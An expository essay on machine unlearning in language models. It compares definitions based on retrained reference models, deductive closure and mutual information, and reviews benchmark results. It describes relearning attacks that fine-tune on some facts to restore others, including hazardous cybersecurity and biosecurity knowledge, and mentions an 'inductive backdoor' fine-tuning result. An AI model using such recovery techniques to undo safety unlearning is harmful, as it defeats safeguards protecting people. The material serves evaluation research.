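A dishonest developer could present a model as a never-trained reference for a text it has memorized, and truthfully say that the text is nowhere in its training data. Liu and colleagues took recent texts that their models could not have seen in training, including part of a newspaper article and a company blog post, and generated up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. They replaced tokens with random ones at regular intervals in some versions, and randomly switched letters between upper and lower case in others. No damaged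 version shared a long run of tokens with the original. After a little fine-tuning on these versions, models often reproduced the original almost perfectly. Larger models generally did better, but one with half a billion weights managed it even when every second token was random.

A never-trained model's success rate therefore combines recall of near-copies in the retain set with inference from other material. An evaluator can't use the rate to show that a removed fact is inferable without separating the two. The evaluator could search the retain set for near-copies or, as Liu and colleagues did, train several reference models with increasingly strict filters and see where the success rate drops. If the rate falls sharply once the near-copies are gone, most of the successes were recall.

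Someone who cares only about the influence of the listed documents can accept recall from a near-copy, because deleting those documents would not have prevented it. But someone who excuses the unlearned model because the fact could be inferred can't apply that excuse when the model is reciting text from a second copy.

### Too narrow or too wide

Cooper, Bogen and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that any boundary around the data to remove will leave out something relevant or take in something that should have stayed. In their main example, a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman it finds, but photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween would remain. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form might work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose.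 They describe the choice between boundaries as difficult and perhaps arbitrary, and conclude that a retrained model is hard to interpret as a baseline.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the narrow case with CommonCanvas, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Every image in its training data has a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work under stated conditions, and the data include no unlicensed copies of Disney's copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. In that respect, CommonCanvas is what a developer would get by deleting all such images and retraining. Yet given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it draws a recognizable Mickey Mouse that Cooper and colleagues think a court could find substantially similar to the original.

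CommonCanvas's training data include people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World, and Mickey Mouse appears in some of them. The model therefore did not infer the character from general knowledge about mice. It can serve as a narrow reference, one never trained on Disney's own pictures, but not as a broad reference, one never trained on any image of the character. Building the broad reference would also require finding and removing the holiday photographs, and then deciding whether to remove images of toys, costumes and other cartoon mice.

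The same difficulty arises when a person who wants her photographs removed also appears in the background of other people's photographs, and when a developer wants to remove dangerous chemistry but keep ordinary chemistry.

The argument is strongest for broad concepts and weaker for some individual facts. Any document that gives the woman's phone number has to contain its digits in some form. A developer that searched for the usual ways of writing them would miss a few documents, such as a scanned image of the number, but the set to remove is fairly clear. There is no such clear set for her country. A mention of a Lisbon dentist or a Portuguese public holiday could make the right answer a little more likely, but there is no clear point at which such a page begins to "express" the fact. The broad reference is therefore easiest to define for arbitrary facts like the phone number, which nobody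 thinks a model could infer, and hardest to define for inferable facts like the country, which are the ones people disagree about.

Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing the data. In DUSK, a benchmark of fictional professors, the designers know which documents state each fact because they wrote all of them. With real data, evaluators can at least state which boundary they used and report how the result changes under a stricter one. They still have to choose a boundary, but readers can see how much the choice affects the result.

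### Retraining as proof of causation

An uncertain boundary also undermines the use of retrained models as evidence in US copyright cases. An artist who claims that a model's output is too similar to her work has to prove copying, and the company can defend itself by showing that it created the output independently. Cooper and colleagues consider a company that retrains its model without the artist's work, finds that the new model produces a similar image, and argues that her work therefore didn't cause the original output.

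They call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". Other copies of the work may remain in the training data, along with derivative works such as parodies or fan art. Some of those may be lawful and still lead the model to the same image. The company has deleted the artist's file but kept other people's versions of it, so the similar output isn't evidence that the model arrived at the image independently.

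The artist might use the same experiment to argue that her work was responsible for the similar image if it disappears after retraining. Cooper and colleagues find this argument somewhat more convincing than the company's but still flawed, because training is partly random, and two models trained on identical data can respond differently to the same prompt. This flaw looks easier to fix than the company's. Training many models with and without the work would show whether the difference exceeds chance, although few artists could pay for it. More training runs would not help the company, since each would use the same undetected copies.

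The developer in the woman's case could make the same mistake as the company. It might retrain without her file, find that the new model still gives her phone number, and tell her that the file was not the source. The experiment does show that deleting the file alone would not have kept her number private, but the original model may still have learned from the file. Since no model could have inferred the number, another copy is almost certainly still in the training data.

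## The stricter demand that the fact cannot be derived

A developer who compares an unlearned model with a never-trained one accepts any answer that the never-trained model could also have reached. Under a stricter standard, the developer has removed a fact only if it can no longer be derived, strictly or with high probability, from the facts that remain in the model. Suppose the sentence saying that the woman lives in Portugal is gone from the model, but the model still contains the facts that she cycles to the Lisbon office every morning and that Lisbon is in Portugal. By this standard, the developer has not yet removed her country of residence.

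### Deductive closure

Wu, Yadav and colleagues define this standard formally in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* and call it deep unlearning. They treat a model's knowledge as a list of facts, each connecting two things by a relation, as in "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". Rules state which facts together imply another fact. For example, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y.

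The deductive closure of a list of facts is the list itself plus everything that follows from it under the rules. To build it, one applies every rule, adds the conclusions to the list, and repeats this with the longer list until the rules yield nothing new. Let K be the facts the original model knows, U the facts that an unlearning method removed, R the rules, and Ω(K \ U, R) the closure of what is left. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact k if

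k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

which means that k is not in that closure. If the model has lost k but k is still in the closure, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

This definition doesn't require the model to do the deducing. Someone can ask it who Camila's husband is, ask separately who Wyatt's father is, and draw the conclusion themselves. A developer therefore can't meet the standard by making the model worse at reasoning.

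### A family example

Suppose that Wyatt has a sister, Nora, and that a developer wants the model to forget that Camila's child is Wyatt. The model also knows six other facts about the family, which restore the deleted one in four ways:

| Facts the model still knows | Rule that restores "Camila's child is Wyatt" |
|---|---|
| Wyatt's mother is Camila | A woman's child is anyone whose mother she is |
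| Camila's husband is Xavier; Wyatt's father is Xavier | A husband's child is also his wife's child |
| Wyatt's sister is Nora; Nora's mother is Camila | A brother and sister have the same mother |
| Wyatt's sister is Nora; Camila's child is Nora | The brother of a woman's child is also her child |

Any one row is enough to derive the target, so the developer has to break all four. It must delete "Wyatt's mother is Camila" and either the fact about Camila's marriage or the fact about who Wyatt's father is. Deleting "Wyatt's sister is Nora" breaks both rows about Nora. Counting the target, the developer has deleted four true facts out of seven. To keep the fact that Nora is Wyatt's sister, it would have to delete both facts linking Nora to Camila instead, for a total of five.

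The number of facts to delete rises if the model also knows the same relationships in reverse. Suppose it knows that Nora's brother is Wyatt, Xavier's child is Wyatt and Xavier's wife is Camila, and suppose the rules let it infer the reverse of each. Deleting "Wyatt's sister is Nora" then has no effect unless "Nora's brother is Wyatt" is deleted too. At least six of the ten facts must be deleted.

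Wu and colleagues call a deletion set minimal if putting back any one of its facts makes the target derivable again. The four-fact and five-fact sets above are both minimal, so a minimal set needn't be the smallest. In the larger families invented for the experiments, blocking a single fact can mean removing more than ten facts. For over half of the facts, a randomized search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

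### One fact among seven hundred

For those experiments, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights, until the models had memorized everything. They then used each of four unlearning methods to try to make each model deeply unlearn a single family fact, and repeated this for 55 facts.

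Each attempt receives two scores. Recall is the share of a minimal deletion set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set it came closest to removing. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows.

Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage, but deep unlearning did much more. When the researchers ran the methods hard enough to reach a recall of at least 0.8, the best average accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. At that accuracy, the model lost roughly 160 other facts to unlearn one. Most of the damage was to facts close to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent kept more than 80 percent of the biographical details but only about 60 percent of the other family facts.

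These figures probably understate the side effects, because a recall of 0.8 does not meet the definition. If a method removes four facts from a minimal set of five and nothing else, its recall is 0.8, but the target can still be derived, since every fact in a minimal set must be removed to prevent that.

### Inference without fixed rules

Fixed rules capture family relationships better than they capture most other knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company's chief executive. A model that no longer states who holds the job may still retain the facts that a certain person oversees operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. No fixed rule establishes from these facts that the person is the chief executive, but each is some evidence for it.

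They therefore replaced the rules with a language model as judge. For each of two models, they chose 200 target facts that the model knew from YAGO3-10, a database of over a million facts built largely from Wikipedia. After applying an unlearning method, they asked the model about related facts, kept those it affirmed with enough confidence, and followed chains of up to three facts from the target's subject. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then read the surviving facts and rated how strongly they supported the target, from 0 to 5. The effectiveness score is the average proportional fall in this rating compared with the original model. A score of 1 means nothing still supports the target, and 0 means unlearning made no difference.

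The score was usually at least a fifth lower when the judge received the related facts than when it received only the model's confidence in the target. For example, a method that combines gradient ascent with training on other facts scored 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B when the judge received only that confidence, and 0.53 when it received the related facts.

In one case, the model's confidence that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto, fell sharply. The model still affirmed that the firm is known for a company called Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. From these two facts, the judge inferred who had created the building. This inference is weak, since an architect can be known for its work with a property company without having designed everything the company owns. The judge had also been given the target fact. Someone who started from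 the same two facts without knowing the answer would have only a hint, so the ratings may overstate what an outsider could recover. Wei and colleagues found that the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 targets, but the students had also been given the targets.

### Cutting the supporting facts

A developer could also try to remove the related facts that support a target. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, published in September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues tested how much other knowledge a model loses when this is done. They used facts about Harry Potter characters. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from Arthur Weasley being the father of both. For each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, they chose the 100 known facts supported by the most chains of other known facts.

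They compared three forget sets. One held only the targets, and another added every supporting fact their search found. The third added only enough supporting facts to break every chain found, chosen to have the lowest total weight, where a fact has more weight the more confident the model is of it. The table gives results for negative preference optimization, which makes the deleted answers less likely than they were in the original model, combined with further training on retained facts. "Chains weakened" is the average loss of confidence in the weakest fact of each supporting chain, and a chain scores 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong. "Nearby answers unchanged" covers facts about the same characters that don't support the target.

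| Facts to remove | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and cheapest cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

Removing the smallest set of supporting facts meant to block the derivation worked well on Qwen, but on Gemma it left many of the chains usable. Removing every supporting fact could severely damage the model. With plain gradient ascent on Gemma, it changed every nearby answer and lowered the model's score on a reasoning test from 0.81 to zero.

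The cut also became less effective as the list of targets grew. The chain score, averaged over five methods on Qwen, was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Part of the decline may come from chains that the search missed.

Averaging over chains is also lenient. If a target has 20 supporting chains and the method breaks 19 of them, the score is at least 0.95, yet anyone can still derive the target from the last one. Wang and colleagues' definition of deep unlearning requires every chain to be weak, so even the high scores don't show that a typical target could no longer be derived.

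### What "failure" means without a never-trained model

None of these three studies reports results for a never-trained model in its main experiments. Wu and colleagues could have made one with little compute by fine-tuning a copy of each model on the 699 facts other than the target. If that copy learned all 699 facts, and they imply the target, the target would be in the copy's deductive closure. The copy would then fail the test for deep unlearning, even though it had never seen the target.

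Retraining without the target is therefore only superficial unlearning by this definition. A "failure" here means that the model can still derive the fact, which can happen even if the forget set left no trace in the weights, so the results are not evidence of residual memorization.

The two later studies compare each unlearned model only with the original. Suppose a model that had never read who designed Brookfield Place would score 0.5 on Wei and colleagues' scale. A method that scored 0.53 would then have done about as well as retraining, even though its score makes it look only half successful. Nobody knows the real score for a never-trained model, because the model learned these facts during its main training run and no version of it was trained without them.

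### Models that connect facts by themselves

An outsider can combine a model's answers to infer a deleted fact, but the strict standard matters more if models also draw such conclusions themselves. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether they do, because a developer might delete every explicit statement of a dangerous fact from the training data and still leave hints scattered across other documents.

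In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and a place called "City 50337". The place was Paris, but no document gave its name, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't simply pick a near neighbour. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, using 5,045 training examples for each place. They then asked the model which city each label stood for, without letting it write out any reasoning. It named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred: when asked to pick a typical food of the place from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57 percent.

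The model did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that it had probably worked out the cities during fine-tuning, rather than recalling distances and calculating when asked.

In another experiment, a model trained only on the results of individual coin flips learned something about how biased each coin was. To distinguish a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time, with 90 percent confidence, it had to combine at least 122 flips. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down the function, though they struggled with more complicated ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both.

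Later work found similar effects with less artificial material. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless details that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identifies him, but the model began to answer as Hitler. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reviews related findings, including a model that described its own code as insecure after training on insecure code that wasn't labelled as such. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can also use facts from earlier training data to draw inferences about examples given later.

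In most of these experiments, researchers put the clues in a small, purpose-built dataset. In ordinary training data, the clues are scattered among billions of unrelated sentences, which could make the inference harder. Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it where it would matter for safety. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and the experiments didn't let them reason in writing, as current models routinely do. The results are therefore better read as a minimum for what a current model can infer.

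They also reveal a kind of inference that doesn't fit the family example. Deleting one marriage can break a chain of inference in a family, but the model could lose hundreds of distances for City 50337 and still identify it as Paris. Three accurate distances are usually enough for a person with a globe to locate a city. If the rules include geometry, deep unlearning would therefore require deleting nearly all of the 5,045 examples about Paris.

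### Why the source of an answer might not matter

The main argument for the strict standard is that whoever wants a fact doesn't care how the model reached it. If the model refuses to tell the woman's violent former partner which country she lives in, he can ask which office she cycles to and work out the country from the answer. Wei and colleagues therefore count a fact as unlearned only if a strong adversary can't infer it from the model's answers to direct or indirect questions.

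The argument applies only when the fact is removed to keep it secret, and even then the model may not be the only source. Removing the newsletter's contents from one model would not stop her former partner from reading about her commute in the newsletter on her employer's website. It might stop someone less persistent, since a model can connect the newsletter to her name in seconds, while a person would first have to find the newsletter. The strict standard protects her most when the supporting facts are hard to find or connect without the model.

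### Losing true and permitted facts

To keep one fact from being derived, a developer has to remove other true facts that nobody asked it to remove. The fact that Nora is Wyatt's sister is as much about Nora as about Camila. In the woman's case, the developer would have to remove either her commute or the location of Lisbon.

Defenders of the standard can reply that a developer should remove the least valuable facts that break every chain, as Wang and colleagues do. A model is surer of where Lisbon is than of how one employee gets to work, so their method would remove the fact about the commute, which seems the right choice. There is also some evidence that methods can separate supporting facts from their neighbours. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, 6 percent of the original supporting facts survived, while 94 percent of answers about other nearby facts stayed the same.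 But separating facts is harder when their meanings are close. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark that tests deep unlearning with chains of two and three facts, reports that a method designed to protect neighbouring facts still reduced accuracy on those most entangled with the target.

The reply reduces the loss, but it doesn't entitle the developer to impose it. A model's confidence in a fact measures how well the model has learned it, which has little to do with who is entitled to have the fact kept. By this measure, removing an obscure researcher's only published discovery would count as a small loss. Such losses are easier to justify when someone's safety depends on the secret than when a person merely wants an old document deleted.

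### Who chooses the rules

Whether a fact is derivable depends on which inferences the rules allow. Letting the rules reverse relationships was alone enough to increase the smallest deletion set in the family example from four facts to six. As printed, two of Wu and colleagues' ten rules for deriving a "child" fact would count a child's husband or wife as a child too. This is probably a misprint, but a developer who applied those rules would delete facts that don't support the target.

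Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, show how much the type of inference tested can affect an unlearning result. They wrote questions that a model can answer only by using a deleted fact as a step. For example, after deleting the fact that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they might ask on which continent he held citizenship. These questions test what can be inferred from the deleted fact, whereas deep unlearning concerns whether other facts imply it. Both depend on which patterns of reasoning the evaluator includes. On Llama 3.1 8B, one unlearning method reduced accuracy by 64 percent on questions that chain two facts together, but by only 28 percent on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence to a false premise. On Qwen3-14B, another method reduced accuracy by 80 percent on direct questions and not at all on the backward ones.

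One reply is that the definition openly depends on a set of rules, so an evaluator can publish the rules and let others add to them. Another is to use a judge that can recognize any kind of inference. But Wei and colleagues found that their judge sometimes missed inferences with several steps, and that human raters missed some when they had 50 to 100 facts to read. The standard also changes as judges get better at reasoning, so a model that passed last year may fail this year without any change to its weights. That might be acceptable to someone worried about real adversaries, whose tools also improve, but a changing standard is a poor basis for telling a person that her data are gone for good.

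### Inferences that are only probable

Most inferences outside mathematics are uncertain. Even the rule about Camila's husband can fail in a real family, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. The woman who cycles to the Lisbon office every morning might be on a six-month posting from Spain. A deductive closure can't represent this uncertainty, since a fact is either in it or not. If the rules contain only certain inferences, the woman's country will pass as removed even when almost anyone could guess it. If they contain every plausible inference, the closure will include many falsehoods, and the developer will have to delete facts that barely support the target.

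Wei and colleagues answer this objection by having the judge score how strongly the remaining facts support the target, instead of checking whether the target is in the closure. A method passes if the score is no higher than a chosen limit, γ (gamma). This fits the examples of the chief executive and the commute much better than fixed rules do. It also takes weak evidence into account, which their results suggest is important. When they showed the judge only the related facts that the model was more confident about, unlearning appeared more effective, so the less certain facts had been helping the judge infer the targets.

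The difficulty is then choosing γ. With a limit of zero, the developer would have to remove anything that makes Portugal even slightly more likely, such as the woman's surname or the fact that her employer has an office there. With a high limit, a fairly confident guess would pass. Wei and colleagues' main results are average falls in the rating, with no fixed γ, so readers can rank the methods but can't tell whether any passed.

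## Telling stored information from guessing and inference

When an unlearned model still names the woman's country, it may be recalling her file, inferring the country from other documents or guessing, and the answer looks the same in each case. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to isolate stored information by defining removal in terms of what the weights contain.

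### Zero mutual information

Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948, the correct year, or 1949. In a second, imaginary world, it was founded in 1949 and every document says so. In each world, a developer trains a model and then makes it unlearn the date. If the unlearning has worked, nobody could tell from the final weights which world the model came from. The weights would still vary between training runs, but not in any way that depended on the year.

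Mutual information measures how far a method falls short of this. Let Y be the answer and W the weights after unlearning. H(Y) is a person's uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before examining the weights, and H(Y | W) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

I(W; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | W)

With two equally likely years, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the weights reveal the year with certainty, the mutual information is also 1 bit. If they let someone name the year correctly 90 percent of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Deeb and Roger count a fact as fully removed only if the mutual information is zero.

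Suppression doesn't meet this definition, because it leaves the year in the weights. Training the model to give the wrong year doesn't meet it either, because when there are only two options, a reliably wrong answer is as informative as a right one. A commenter on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024), a post about the same research, suggested that deleting everything about Harry Potter might leave a gap that a little training on related text would fill with the right stories. If the shape of the gap depends on what the developer deleted, the weights still contain information about the deleted material.

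### Why the definition excludes guessable facts

Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is can tell that it wasn't founded a million years ago, even without having stored its founding date.

Without this restriction, even retraining from scratch would fail the zero-information standard. If the woman lived in Spain, her file would say so, and her employer's newsletter would probably mention that she cycles to the Madrid office. A model trained without the file would still learn from the newsletter, so its weights would depend on where she lives.

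Conditioning on the retain set avoids this:

I(W; Y | retain set) = 0

This holds if the weights give no further information about the answer to someone who already has all the retained documents. A never-trained model always meets this condition, because its weights depend only on those documents and on chance. Suppose 90 percent of the people who cycle to the Lisbon office live in Portugal and the rest live in Spain. A reader of the newsletter has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the woman's country, so on average a leftover trace of her file can add at most that much information. The newsletter gives no information about the seven random digits of her phone number, so a leftover trace could supply all 23 bits.

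The conditional version can miss stored information. If the retained documents already establish the country with certainty, the file removes no further uncertainty, so the conditional mutual information is zero even if the weights still hold the file's sentence about Portugal word for word. The same would happen with the phone number if the retain set contained a near-copy of the file.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

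Nobody can calculate the mutual information between billions of weights and a single answer. Deeb and Roger estimate it with a recovery attack on many facts at once:

1. They collect facts that the original model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another, and split them into two groups, T and V.
2. They apply an unlearning method to both groups.
3. An attacker who has T but not V fine-tunes the unlearned model on T.
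4. They measure how many questions about V the model now answers correctly.

If the unlearning method merely made the model less likely to give the facts, it did so for both T and V, and training on T should reverse the effect for both. This training can't teach the model the answers in V, because T doesn't contain them.

They built four datasets of multiple-choice questions, each with four options:

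| Dataset | Example | Why T shouldn't reveal V |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 | Each question needs the exact year of a different event |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | The moving-coil circuit of a certain type of wattmeter needs a high resistance | T and V come from different groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Attacks that use the hacking tool Metasploit are often detected | They cut 3,260 questions to 785, dropping similar ones and tests of skill |
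| Random Birthdays | Aidan Li was born in 1965 | They generated the names and years at random |

Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, had learned the first three kinds of fact in its main training, and the researchers taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. They then tried three unlearning methods. One combines gradient ascent with further training on retained text, and another trains the model on wrong answers. The third, RMU, disrupts the model's activations (the numbers each layer computes) when a text concerns the unwanted subject. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5 percent.

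They summarize the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

Both models get the same training because practice with the question format could raise accuracy by itself. A rate of 100 percent means the attack undid the unlearning completely. The rate stays above zero even when a model has lost everything, because blind guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scores 80 percent, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of about 31 percent.

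For the facts from the main training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent. Even when the researchers ran RMU on the Years dataset strongly enough to drop accuracy on retained questions to 25 percent, training on T still recovered most of the unlearned dates.

For the birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 percent for the other two methods, about what guessing would give. An earlier version of the paper had reported successful recovery for birthdays too. A reviewer's question led the researchers to discover that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and fixing this changed the result. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. TOFU and MUSE also rely on fine-tuned facts, so they may make unlearning methods look better than they are.

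### What independence rules out

After training on T, the model could answer a question in V correctly because T implied the answer, because retained knowledge implied it, by luck, or because unlearning left a trace of the fact. To conclude that the information is still stored, one must exclude the other three explanations. Comparing accuracy with chance accounts for luck. To exclude inference, Deeb and Roger require that someone who knows all the other facts and the rest of the training data could not realistically guess the remaining fact. For example, if T said that Ana is Rui's twin and that Rui was born in 1965, a correct answer about Ana's birth year would not be evidence of a trace.

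They checked this for the birthdays by taking a model that had never seen any of them and training it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2 percent, only a little above chance (25 percent). They couldn't run the same check on the other datasets, because every version of Llama 3 had already seen those facts.

One of their own examples may break the rule. Juan Carlos became king two days after the dictator Francisco Franco died, and many documents give the date of Franco's death. A model that had lost the year Juan Carlos became king could still infer it from that date.

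Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that the wording of the cybersecurity questions also leaks answers. The right answer was the longest option in 52 percent of the 21 questions on which the attack raised accuracy, but in only 14 percent of the other 7. One question asks what the "max_len" setting does in a testing program, and the right answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. Training on T could teach a model to pick such answers without restoring any deleted fact.

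These leaks probably explain only a small part of the 88 percent, since recovery was also high on MMLU, where T and V cover different subjects. But they show why a high recovery rate is evidence of stored information only to the extent that the facts are independent.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering T would not help uncover V. But Deeb and Roger showed that the attack works in one case where they knew the information was still there. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy on the deleted birthdays fell to 35 percent, and training on T brought it back to 83 percent.

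### Results since 2024

The 88 percent figure is for methods from 2024. Sondej and Yang argue that those methods were easy to reverse because they damaged knowledge that many facts share. In a small model, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also weakened the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84 percent as much. An attacker who trains the model on other facts from the same field repairs the shared knowledge, and the deleted facts come back with it. Sondej and Yang therefore removed from each update the components common to many texts, and stopped unlearning once the model's error on general text rose by 0.1 percent.

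In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a second step that also steers unlearning away from common components. They used the same split into T and V on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Dataset | Original model | RMU, after training on T | Combined method, after training on T |
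|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 54.6 | 31.6 |
| Biosecurity | 64.0 | 49.8 | 26.4 |
| Years | 68.4 | 64.3 | 30.9 |

The combined method brought accuracy close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. It lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by less than 1.5 points, compared with 8 to 20 points for RMU alone.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) report similar progress on three models and five datasets, including facts about real people. After the attack, the probability of the right answers was still much lower than in the original model, and the drop was 4 to 40 times larger than with the best of five older methods. They avoided facts that a model learns by fine-tuning because of the birthday result.

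These methods make low recovery rates harder to interpret. Sondej and colleagues found that older methods and fine-tuning attacks change the same directions in a model's activations, so they confined unlearning to other directions. They also tuned every method's settings to do well against the attack. A score near chance could therefore mean that the facts are gone, or that they are still stored but this kind of fine-tuning can't easily recover them. An attack designed to exploit their method did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which makes removal more plausible but doesn't prove it.

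### Looking for traces inside the model

Another approach is to examine a model's activations directly. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, showed why output tests may not be enough. In 6.2 seconds, they retrained only the final layer of an image classifier so that it would stop naming one of ten kinds of object. On a membership inference test, the retrained classifier came closer to a never-trained model than models produced by five published unlearning methods did, even though its earlier layers were unchanged and still distinguished the "forgotten" objects from the others.

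Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, measure what remains by comparing two models. Let B be the original model's activations on some text, U the unlearned model's activations on the same text, and Y whether the text belongs to the forget set. They divide the information that B and U together give about Y into four parts:

- information found only in B, which they call unlearned knowledge;
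- information found only in U;
- information found in both, which they call residual knowledge;
- information that appears only when someone combines B and U.

The shared part is estimated by training two simple classifiers to recognize forget-set texts, one from each model's activations, and requiring their predictions to agree. On TOFU's fictional authors, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.08 bits after RMU, and 0.002 bits in a model retrained without the deleted authors. The measure also correlated more strongly with the success of a fine-tuning attack (0.60) than a membership inference test did (0.41).

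The method separates erased from surviving information about membership in the forget set, not about the answer to a question, so a retrained model can score almost zero and still guess an author's birthplace from the name. If an evaluator made the birthplace the target instead, residual knowledge would include everything that both models infer from the name, and even a never-trained model would have some. To isolate what the deleted text left behind, the evaluator would also need the never-trained model's activations, and would have to look for birthplace information that the unlearned model has and the never-trained model lacks.

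The low score for RMU also conflicts with the 2024 experiments, in which RMU had high recovery rates even on fine-tuned birthdays. Deeb and Roger had noted that classifiers of this kind do poorly on RMU models, although users can still extract the knowledge with the right prompts. Information can be absent from the activations on a given text and still be in the weights. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, so a low score doesn't establish that unlearning succeeded, though a high one is good evidence that it failed.

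### Facts both remembered and inferable

There are two criteria for hard cases. An unlearned model passes the behavioural criterion if it gives the fact about as often as a never-trained model does. It passes the stored-information criterion if its weights reveal nothing about the answer beyond what the retained documents reveal.

A model that still holds the sentence from the woman's file can pass the behavioural test if it could also infer Portugal from the newsletter. It fails the stored-information test if the newsletter leaves some doubt, because the sentence then adds information. If the newsletter leaves no doubt, the model can pass both tests, and an evaluator would have to test for something the model couldn't infer from the newsletter, such as the phone number in the same file.

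A better test is possible when the forget set covers many people. Suppose 100 employees cycle to the Lisbon office, 90 from homes in Portugal and 10 from homes in Spain, and only their deleted files record where each one lives. A never-trained model would answer "Portugal" for all of them and be right 90 times. A model that had kept the information in the files would also be right about the ten in Spain. The two models differ by only 10 percentage points in overall accuracy, but by 100 on the employees who live in Spain. Evaluators who want to detect stored facts should therefore look for cases where the retained evidence suggests the wrong answer.

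Looking inside the model might also help. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that a model's answer that Astrid Lindgren came from Sweden can come from a stored fact or from her name sounding Swedish. They collected examples of each kind, and counted an answer as a guess if it didn't recur when they reworded the question. To get answers based only on name cues, they used invented people, who could not have been in the training data. In a standard set of 1,209 correct answers that other researchers had treated as recalled facts, they judged that 510 probably relied on such cues.

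They also found that recall depended more on the middle layers, while guesses and name-based answers depended more on late ones. But their examples of recall excluded answers that a name could give away, so the results don't show what happens when a model can use both recall and the name. They used GPT-2 and Llama 2, which are several generations old.

An unlearned model can differ internally from a retrained one for reasons other than traces of the deleted data. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with ten retrained ones. One method reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but it left the model's activations on those images less similar to the retrained models' than the original model's had been. Another method produced a model whose similarity to the retrained ones was close to zero, but that model's accuracy on retained images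 had fallen to 28 percent, so much of the difference was probably general damage.

### Conclusions that the model stores during training

A model can also store a fact that no document states. In experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, a model apparently inferred during fine-tuning that "City 50337" was Paris. Similarly, a model trained on the newsletter might store the conclusion that the woman lives in Portugal and later recall it without inferring it again.

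If a never-trained model stores the same conclusion just as firmly, the unlearned model passes both tests. The conclusion is in the unlearned model's weights, but it came from retained documents and isn't residual memorization. Only the original, unconditional definition would count this as a failure, which is another reason to restrict that definition to unguessable facts. Finding a fact in the weights, or showing that a model recalls it instead of working it out, therefore doesn't show where the fact came from.

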